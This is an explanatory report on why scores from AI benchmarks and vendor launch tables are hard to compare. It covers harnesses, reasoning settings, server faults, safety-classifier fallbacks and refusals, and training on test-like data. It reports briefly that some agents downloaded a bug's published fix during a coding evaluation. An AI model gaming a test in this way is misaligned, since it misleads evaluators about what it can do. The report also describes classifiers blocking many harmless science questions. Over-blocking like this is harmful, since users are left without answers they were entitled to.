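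Which model scores higher depends on how these broken attempts are counted. With ReAct, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 13 points ahead of Opus. With the planner, actor and rater, Opus led 84% to 75% when the broken attempts were excluded. If they count as wrong, Opus drops to roughly 70% and remains behind Gemini.

### Whether rankings survive a change of harness

The common reassurance that changing the harness shifts scores but not rankings comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), a study of eight benchmarks and 33 harnesses. Ndzomga wanted to save money by running agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks. In one check, Ndzomga chose the tasks using data from all harnesses but one, then used agents' results on those tasks to predict how agents in the remaining harness would do on the full benchmark. The share of variation that the predicted scores explained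 fell to 0.65, from 0.90 when the data included every harness. The predicted rankings held up well, with about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order.

But Ndzomga used each agent's results on some tasks to predict its rank on all of them, without changing its harness. Someone comparing vendors needs to know whether two harnesses would rank the same models alike. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this agreement directly on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a coding benchmark (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95), and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark (0.00 to 0.58), so both estimates are rough. On Online Mind2Web, Ndzomga's correlation between predicted and actual ranks stayed above 0.90. A few tasks can therefore predict an agent's rank accurately on a benchmark where a different harness might give its model a different rank.

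### One harness for all, or the best for each

An evaluator can run every model in one common harness or give each model the harness that suits it best. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do.

A shared harness gives every model the same prompts and tools, but it may suit one of the models badly. The scores below come from Yao and colleagues, and the gaps are calculated from those scores.

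| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Gap | Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | Gemma-4-31B (Google) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 60.0 | 11.6 | 61.7 | 59.0 | 2.7 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 69.5 | 1.5 | 65.1 | 59.3 | 5.8 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 67.0 | 4.5 | 25.9 | 52.7 | −26.8 |
| Best of seven for each model | 73.1 | 69.5 | 3.6 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 5.5 |

The gaps between models change with the harness, so a row may not be a fair comparison even though all its models had the same one. OpenAI's lead over Moonshot is almost eight times as large in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and Qwen goes from slightly ahead of Gemma to far behind it in Goose.

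Picking the best harness for each model removes such mismatches but risks tuning to the test. The highest of seven scores is partly luck, and a vendor can try many more than seven set-ups on its own model. In Yao and colleagues' results, giving each of the ten models its own best harness, instead of OpenCode for all, raised the average from 67.4 to 68.4. When they chose the harnesses on one part of the tasks and measured the gain on the rest, the average changed by no more than 0.14 points, so most of the one-point improvement was probably luck. The share of tasks completed perfectly did rise, by 2.5 to 2.7 points, which suggests that matching harnesses to models has some real value.

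A model doesn't always score highest in its vendor's own harness. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. But a model trained heavily on one harness can adapt less well to others. They cite a study in which models fine-tuned on recordings from one harness lost up to 29 points in another.

Comparing each vendor's model in its own harness is still useful to someone buying the whole product, but it doesn't isolate the difference between the models. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test of scientific work, Opus 5 in Claude Code beat GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex by 67.6 to 61.2 in chemistry and materials science, but scored lower in biology and physics. Four models ran in both harnesses, and neither harness was consistently better.

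### Reasoning effort and limits

More reasoning usually raises scores, up to a point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects. The test uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. Fable 5.1 scored 1611 at high effort, 1686 at the next setting up and 1694 at maximum. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 1685 at maximum. Fable leads Opus by 9 points when both run at maximum, but would trail by 74 if Fable were listed at high effort and Opus at maximum.

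Each vendor names its own reasoning settings, so two models on settings with the same name may not do the same amount of reasoning. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* for the first Muse Spark model describes running every model at its highest setting, which was "high" for Gemini, "xhigh" for GPT and "max" for Claude. This is fair in that each model gets its best setting, but some may use far more computation than others.

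The effect of reasoning can also depend on the harness. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hardest tasks, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. With 45 tasks, though, each rise amounts to only one or two tasks.

Limits on tokens and time hurt models that work slowly or write at length, but the number of attempts that hit a limit is a poor measure of the points lost. Liu and Han gave OpenCode a longer time limit with Qwen3.8-27B, which removed every timeout but changed the number of passed tasks by only one. With the same model, mini-SWE-agent ran out of room for its conversation history on 11 of the 45 tasks because it doesn't summarise old steps. The other two harnesses do summarise them, but still failed most of those 11 tasks.

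### Computing resources and the test environment

On agentic tests, the model runs programs, so the computer it runs them on can affect the score. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model, harness and tasks in six configurations, from strict enforcement of those recommendations to no limit.

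| Resource limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Under the strict limit, the system killed a program as soon as it used more memory than recommended. Tripling the limit prevented most of these crashes but barely changed the success rate, since most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit was raised further, success rose faster than errors fell, because the extra memory let the model use approaches that would not have worked before. On a statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries, which uses up a small memory limit before they write any code, while others write the mathematics from scratch and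 need much less memory.

A tight memory limit favours models that use little memory, while a generous one favours models that rely on memory-intensive tools. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction in several Claude models but varied in size, and it has not rigorously tested other vendors' models. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agentic tests unless the configurations are public and match.

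Internet access can affect scores more than memory does. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents could use the web, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix for the bug in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. Document format can also lower every model's score. Anthropic warns that all models score substantially lower on OfficeQA, a test of questions about office documents, when they have to read the raw PDF files.

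### Grading

A grader can give partial credit or count only complete successes, and the choice can change how models rank. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page lists both kinds of score for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Opus 5 leads Meta's model by 68.3 to 66.9 with partial credit, but Meta's model leads by 32.0 to 31.4 when only complete successes count. Both leads are small, so it would be safer to call the two models equal.

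A strong model can look weak when it must meet every criterion to pass a task. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark of legal assignments where the median task had 56 criteria, Fable 5.1 met 90.8% of the individual criteria but completed only 19.1% of the tasks perfectly. The 19.1% is more useful to someone who needs finished work, while the 90.8% is more informative about how close the model usually gets.

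### Launch tables from several sources

A single table in a vendor's model announcement can contain all these differences. In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Each published a table comparing its model with rivals. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) traced the figures and concluded that the tables combined scores from the vendors' own runs, public leaderboards and each other's announcements.

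The widest disagreement was over AutomationBench, a benchmark from the software company Zapier. In it, an agent has to complete a business task in a simulated company with dozens of apps.

| Vendor that published the table | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.9% | 19.6% | 7.3 points |
| Meta | 50.3% | 46.7% | 3.6 points |

Opus 5 leads in both tables, but its lead in Meta's is half as large. The odds ratio also falls, from about 1.5 to 1.2, so the change isn't just an effect of the percentage scale.

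The vendors' documents explain only part of this. Anthropic's system card attributes the 26.9% to Zapier's leaderboard, which uses a private task set. The card discusses the benchmark only for Claude models, and the 19.6% comes from Marie's reading of Anthropic's announcement. Meta's page gives the scores but doesn't identify the task set or harness. Meta's methodology document, as Marie describes it, allows comparison figures from Meta's own tests, official leaderboards or other vendors' disclosures, so the 50.3% and 46.7% could have come from any of these. The task sets most likely differed, since a private set implies a public one, but the harness or scoring may have differed too.

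Meta's and Anthropic's tables may each be sound, but comparing scores across them would be a serious mistake. On AutomationBench, Meta lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 49.6% and Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 31.4%, which would put Muse Spark 18 points ahead. Yet Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 on Zapier's private tasks, and Opus 5 is slightly ahead of Muse Spark in Meta's own table.

Matching scores can also mislead, because one vendor may have taken its figure from another. Anthropic and Google both report 75.4% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta reports 68.3%. Marie found that Google's methodology document cites Anthropic's announcement as the source of its figure, so the two matching scores are only one measurement. Marie also noticed that OpenAI's table repeats whole sequences of Anthropic's figures, such as 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and considers this strong evidence that OpenAI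 copied them.

Marie accepts that copying a published score can be fairer than rerunning a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness, but worries about unequal effort. The new model may get the newest harness, the highest reasoning effort and a long search for good settings, while its rivals' scores are older and come from someone else's tests.

Vendors have different rules for comparing their models fairly with rivals'. Anthropic generally takes rivals' scores from their own publications or public leaderboards, but it ran GPT and Gemini models itself on several biology and chemistry tests, with network access at least as permissive as Claude's. For the first Muse Spark, Meta used the higher of a rival's published score and the score from its own rerun, which slightly favours the rival because both scores are noisy. But on coding and agentic tests, where the setup matters most, Meta relied on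 the published scores.

### How well vendors' own scores hold up

Differences between score tables don't mean that vendors exaggerate their own results. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight leading models, one per vendor, released between 2023 and 2025. The published score for Mistral's model came from an outside evaluator, and Mistral had endorsed it.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
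|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the published scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant. The published scores were higher for six of the eight models, but averaged only 0.7 points higher across all eight. Because of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores, a difference would have had to be about 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. The 10-point discrepancy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have been large enough, but this check covered only one model per vendor, and Anthropic's was Opus 4.1.

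GPQA Diamond needs almost no harness, so this result doesn't carry over to agentic tests. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Toolathlon, a test of office tasks that gives models more than 600 tools. Its own scores for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were 79.9% and 74.7%, while the public leaderboard had them at 76.2% and 71.6%. Anthropic traced the difference to attempts in which the leaderboard's harness produced nothing, 11 out of 324 for Opus and 8 for Sonnet. The leaderboard counts these as failures, and without them the scores agree within the usual variation between runs. The failures lowered both models' scores by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed. But comparing Anthropic's figure for one model with the leaderboard's figure for another vendor's would have overstated Anthropic's relative score by about three points.

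## How access, refusals and substitute models change scores

After choosing a prompt, a harness and a grader, an evaluator usually reaches the model through a company's servers. A server may cut an answer short or ignore a setting. A safety filter may block the question or pass it to a weaker model. The evaluator then publishes the score under the requested model's name, even if another model wrote some of the answers.

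### The same weights on different servers

An open-weight model's score can depend on which provider runs it, even though every provider starts from the same weights. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, varying only the provider. It ran each combination of model and provider four times, retried failed requests up to three times, and counted any that still failed as wrong answers. Every model's score differed between providers, by more for some models than for others.

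Many of the causes lay in how the models were served, not in the models themselves. Some providers received too many requests and rejected some of them, a common problem with Zhipu's GLM-4.6. Others returned empty answers, or cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, so Epoch AI left out the providers that didn't allow that many. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. As a result, gpt-oss-120b performed the same there at low, medium and high effort.

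A fault like Bedrock's can hide a real effect. Suppose a researcher found that more reasoning raises one vendor's scores, then repeated the test on gpt-oss-120b through Bedrock. The difference in scores between the reasoning conditions would be close to zero however many times they ran the test, and the reference score would look normal.

Epoch AI counted errors as failures to show how faulty service can affect a score. It normally clears the errors before publishing its own results. It also found that providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix bugs over time, but evaluators want to test new models immediately, and this early testing can make open models look further behind closed ones than they are.

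In August 2025, Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, at high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) records the results on 15 August and again on 20 August, after some hosts had made fixes. Each score is the median of 32 runs.

| Host | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
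| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

The test has 30 problems, so Parasail was one problem behind the leaders and Azure was four behind. A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure had been running old software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting and used medium effort for every request. On Azure, gpt-oss-120b would have looked 10 points worse than another model that scored 90%, when it was really about 3 points better. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, so its 36.7% is more like a different model's score. Nobody had explained Amazon's low score when Willison wrote. The fault that Epoch AI later found on Bedrock might explain it, but Epoch AI saw that fault only on requests sent through OpenRouter.

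A provider may offer several interfaces to the same model. Evaluators often use OpenAI's Chat Completions format because almost every provider accepts it, but it doesn't always support all of a model's features. MiniMax, a Chinese vendor, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and Chat Completions. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. These are the vendors' own figures, on different tests, but they suggest that a common interface may lower some models' scores far more than others'.

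A similar dispute arose in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles. According to The Decoder, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Anthropic's Opus 5 when run with OpenAI's latest interface and two extra settings. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that all of a vendor's customers can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different vendors creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

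### The Claude Fable 5 case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies, with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

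The handling of a flagged request depended on how the evaluator reached the model. Anthropic's apps, including Claude Code, automatically switched flagged requests to Opus. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic told users the apps would label each response with the model that answered. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, notes that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer text. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could therefore attribute Opus's answers to Fable.

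Through the API, a flagged request got no answer unless the evaluator had asked for a fallback. According to Anthropic's documentation, the API returns a refusal as a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason. A harness that checks only for error codes could pass the empty reply to the grader, which would mark it wrong. The stop reason is the same when the model itself declines a request, so the evaluator has to check another field to see whether a classifier blocked it.

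An evaluator who asks for a fallback may not get one. *Fallbacks*, a page in the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, says that the option works only on Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, and for batch requests. With the same settings, an evaluator could therefore get a mixture of answers from Fable and Opus by one route and refusals with no substitute answer by another.

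Four evaluators handled the problem in different ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable before launch with the fallback on and published the blended result. Fable scored 64.9 on the evaluator's ten-benchmark Intelligence Index, about 5 points ahead of the best model from any other vendor. The fallback triggered on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the blended score for Fable and Opus 4.8 was 53%, more than 7 points above Opus alone. Opus answered the 9% of questions that Fable refused. If Opus did about as well on those questions as on the whole test, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points. Fable would then have scored about 49% if refusals counted as failures, which is still higher than Opus's score.

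Vals AI, another independent evaluator, also ran Fable with the fallback on, but published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. The two scores on its overall index were almost the same, 75.14% and 74.92%. Fable's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from 2nd to 94th. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also lists Terminal-Bench 2.1, MMLU Pro and MMMU among the benchmarks where the fallback mattered most.

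Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, separated the tasks that Fable handled alone from those that Opus took over. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex. On the tasks that Fable handled alone, it passed 22.8%, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On the tasks diverted to Opus, the pass rate was 17.6%. Over all the tasks, Fable passed 22.0% and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%, so including the diverted tasks widened the gap from 1 point to 2.

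These figures are slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which would put the combined pass rate at about 21%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diverted tasks differently.

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize's questions lose their value if they leak, so it requires every model provider it tests to agree to keep no data. It offered to publish results if it could test Fable without handing over the questions.

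### What each scoring rule measures

Vals AI's two GPQA Diamond scores are both correct but measure different things. The table adds two other ways of handling the blocked questions.

| Rule | What the score estimates | Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Count the substitute's answers | How often a user with the fallback on gets a right answer | 93.18% |
| Count refusals as failures | How often a user without the fallback gets a right answer | 55.56% |
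| Drop the refused questions | How often Fable is right when it answers | About 94% |
| Lift the safeguards | How often the underlying model is right | Requires special access |

The 94% is an estimate based on Vals AI's two scores, not a figure it published. The scores differ by 37.6 points, which is the share of the test that the classifiers blocked and Opus then got right. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the test, and at most the 44.4% that Fable didn't get right. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* appears to give that model 92.42% on the whole test. If Opus was equally accurate on the blocked questions, the classifiers blocked about 41% of the test, and Fable got about 94% of the rest right. Without that assumption, Fable's accuracy on the rest could be anywhere from 89% to 100%.

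The blended 93.18% is less than a point above Opus's own score, and each score has a margin of about 2 points, so the difference doesn't show whether Fable is better than Opus at these questions. The 55.56% isn't a good measure of scientific knowledge either, because blocked questions score zero. Blind guesses on those questions would be right a quarter of the time, which would have raised the score to about 66%.

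The scoring rule can also change the size of a drop. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of the questions it attempts, original or reworded, and its substitute correctly answers 80%. The classifiers block 5% of the original questions and 25% of the reworded ones, perhaps because the rewording added technical terms.

| Rule | Original questions | Reworded questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the substitute's answers | 89.5% | 87.5% | 2 points |
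| Count refusals as failures | 85.5% | 67.5% | 18 points |
| Drop the refused questions | 90% | 90% | 0 points |

Rewording doesn't affect this model's accuracy, but a researcher who counted refusals as failures would report an 18-point drop. The same experiment on another vendor's model, without the classifiers that cause these refusals, might show no drop, and the researcher could easily conclude that the second model was more robust.

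### Why dropping refused questions is risky

Dropping refused questions gives the right score in that example only because the blocked questions were no harder than the rest. Classifiers block by topic, so the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the full test.

Suppose one model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 54 of the other 60 right, or 90%. A second model answers all 100 and gets 85 right, including 57 of the 60 that the first answered. The first model seems to lead by 90% to 85%, but on the 60 questions that both answered, the second leads by 95% to 90%. Agents' Last Exam avoids this error by scoring models on the same questions, though the result still covers only the topics that the classifiers allowed.

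Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable led by 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl left out 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus finished, and it notes that the near-tie covers only tasks Fable did not refuse. Counting those 26 as zeros would lower Fable's score to about 90.3. Opus would then lead by about 1.7 points if it did about as well on them as on the others.

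On agentic tests, whether a task counts as refused can depend on what the model does during it. LatchBio tested the later Fable 5.1 on biology tasks and found that, on most of its benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the analysis had begun. In a typical case, the model had already run four commands, and in 40% of these cases it had opened a file of biological data. A model that gave up before opening the data might never be blocked, so its failure would count towards its score, while a more persistent model's refused attempt would be excluded.

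### Changes after the launch

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after its launch and later restored it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's own benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, Fable's score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while the score on building tasks fell by only 2 points. On APEX-Agents, which tests other professional work, the two releases scored 43.6% and 43.3%. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, and the pattern of results is consistent with that explanation.

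Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 20 points on APEX-SWE in June and by 9.5 after the re-release. Both sets of results are labeled Fable 5, so someone combining them would need the test dates to know which safeguards applied.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with looser safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis (2026) again published a blended score, with either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 as the substitute, and found that the substitutes produced about 4% of the output tokens. This figure can't be compared directly with the 8% for Fable 5 because that was a share of tasks.

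Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, and again gives scores under both rules. The last column below is calculated from its figures.

| Benchmark | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback | Fallback tasks counted as failures | Fallback tasks dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
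| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The highest of Fable 5.1's three scores on it, 41.8%, is almost four times the lowest, 10.69%. The 41.8% covers only the 67 tasks Fable did without a substitute model. Fable might have done much worse on the other 195, where the success rate with a substitute's help was 16.4%. The 10.69% is probably too low, because a task counts as a failure if a substitute took over, even if Fable had already done most of the work.

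Newer Claude models handle refusals differently. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Opus 5 addressed many complaints about Fable 5's fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted substitutes for Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback through the API, so an evaluator has to resend refused requests to another model.

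### Ability removed in training

A vendor can also reduce an ability before release by changing the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text. According to the summary of the post in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot found that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in an earlier stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. It removed both from the released version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

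Moonshot then gave its own hacking test to the released model and to a version trained without the removal. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run whatever code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for two other models.

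| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

As released, Moonshot's model trails DeepSeek's by almost 5 points, but it would have led by almost 5 without the removal. A reader who didn't know about the removal might conclude that DeepSeek was better at building models with this skill.

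But the differences may amount to only one or two tasks. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved, though a multiple of 21 would fit too. If the test had 21 tasks, the released model solved two fewer than the unfiltered version, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The improvement over Kimi K3 is far larger, and Maier points out that 81% is still high for a model that anyone can download.

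### Ranking the model or the service

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report both a model's best score and how much of its ability users receive. A score measured without the classifiers describes a version of Fable that the public can't use. The article also concedes that the main weakness of ranking the service is that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, making the score out of date.

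A service score also depends on who uses the service. Anthropic says that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, yet the classifiers blocked about 41% of the biology, chemistry and physics questions in GPQA Diamond. Sessions and questions are different units, but the contrast is large enough to show that GPQA Diamond is a poor guide to most people's experience of Fable. At launch, Opus would have answered many of a biologist's questions in place of Fable, but very few from someone writing ordinary software.

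The case for ranking the underlying model rather than the service is strongest when the question is what a vendor can build or how dangerous its models could be. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, but it made no progress in Anthropic's own tests of offensive hacking, which were run with the classifiers set to block requests and no fallback. A ranking of services could therefore put Fable 5 last on a skill where its underlying model might come first.

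The choice matters less for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model itself. The released Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's test, and that is the relevant score both for someone choosing a model and for someone worried about its misuse. The 90.5% score is mainly evidence of what Moonshot can build.

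## How training on similar material changes comparisons

Moonshot lowered one of Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores by removing security material from its training. Adding material that resembles a benchmark raises the score, and vendors differ in how much of it they use. Material that includes the test itself is contamination. Researchers use the term "training on the test task" when the material only prepares the model for that kind of question.

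Training on the test task is legitimate. A language model first learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, which prepares it poorly for four-option questions, so developers add examples of questions and answers. This also helps users, who ask questions too. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) collects examples from vendors' technical reports. Alibaba put instruction data into the early training of its Qwen models, while Google and Meta chose the mix of texts for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores. The paper compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

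Training on questions in a test's format distorts comparisons between model families. Suppose two families are equally good at chemistry, but only one was trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions. That one will probably score higher on a multiple-choice chemistry test, and a reader will conclude that it is better at chemistry.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Outsiders can't remove this practice from a finished model, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model more of it. They took 56 base models, which had no separate training as chatbots, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, roughly when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this formula:

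A = α × max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, r is the chance score, and cₑ is the point below which models score at chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal computing power.

They then fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The older models gained far more than the newer ones.

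| Benchmark | Newer models' lead | Size of the difference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 |

Results on ARC and HellaSwag are evidence against contamination as the main cause. In their usual format, the prompt doesn't list the answer options, and the evaluator checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, though they should have led in both formats if they had memorised the questions. Their lead on MMLU also disappeared when the options weren't listed, so it came mostly from being better at multiple choice rather than from greater knowledge.

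The same adjustment removed the visible differences between three model families. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored near chance. (Pythia's training data probably contained very few test-like questions.) Afterwards, the three families scored similarly at equal training compute, though models trained with more compute still scored higher. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plot this comparison but don't quantify it.

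### Rankings after the adjustment

Different benchmarks often rank the same models differently, and one reason may be that some models have trained more than others on material similar to the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models from six families on 24 benchmarks, with and without first fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's own training questions.

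They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank all the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, was one of the outliers, and its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

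Fine-tuning also made the table of scores nearly one-dimensional. A single number per model could account for 70% of the variation without fine-tuning and 86% with it. Among the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. A model's number tends to be higher if it was trained with more computing power. Much of what looks like specialisation, such as one family being good at maths and another at reading, may therefore be a difference in preparation. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, which makes a single strong-to-weak dimension more likely. Two leading models of similar strength could still have different specialities.

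Fine-tuning might have created the agreement. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well each model predicted ordinary text before any fine-tuning. The models' ranking on this measure agreed well with their benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78), so fine-tuning seems to reveal an ordering that already existed.

### Limits of the adjustment

An evaluator can rarely fine-tune a closed model, since doing so requires the weights or the vendor's cooperation. And many benchmarks no longer include training questions.

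The choice of training data also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its score on a maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative starts with reinforcement learning on one solved example. The model then trains on the test questions without the answers, and is rewarded when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. With this method, the choice of example changed the score by less than a point.

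Wang and Heckel applied the adjustment to a Qwen maths model and several versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason better. Those versions' average 27-point lead over the original model almost disappeared. That lead was based on scores in the original papers, so some of it may have come from different test setups. DeepSeek's version, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage, so the adjustment doesn't make all models equal.

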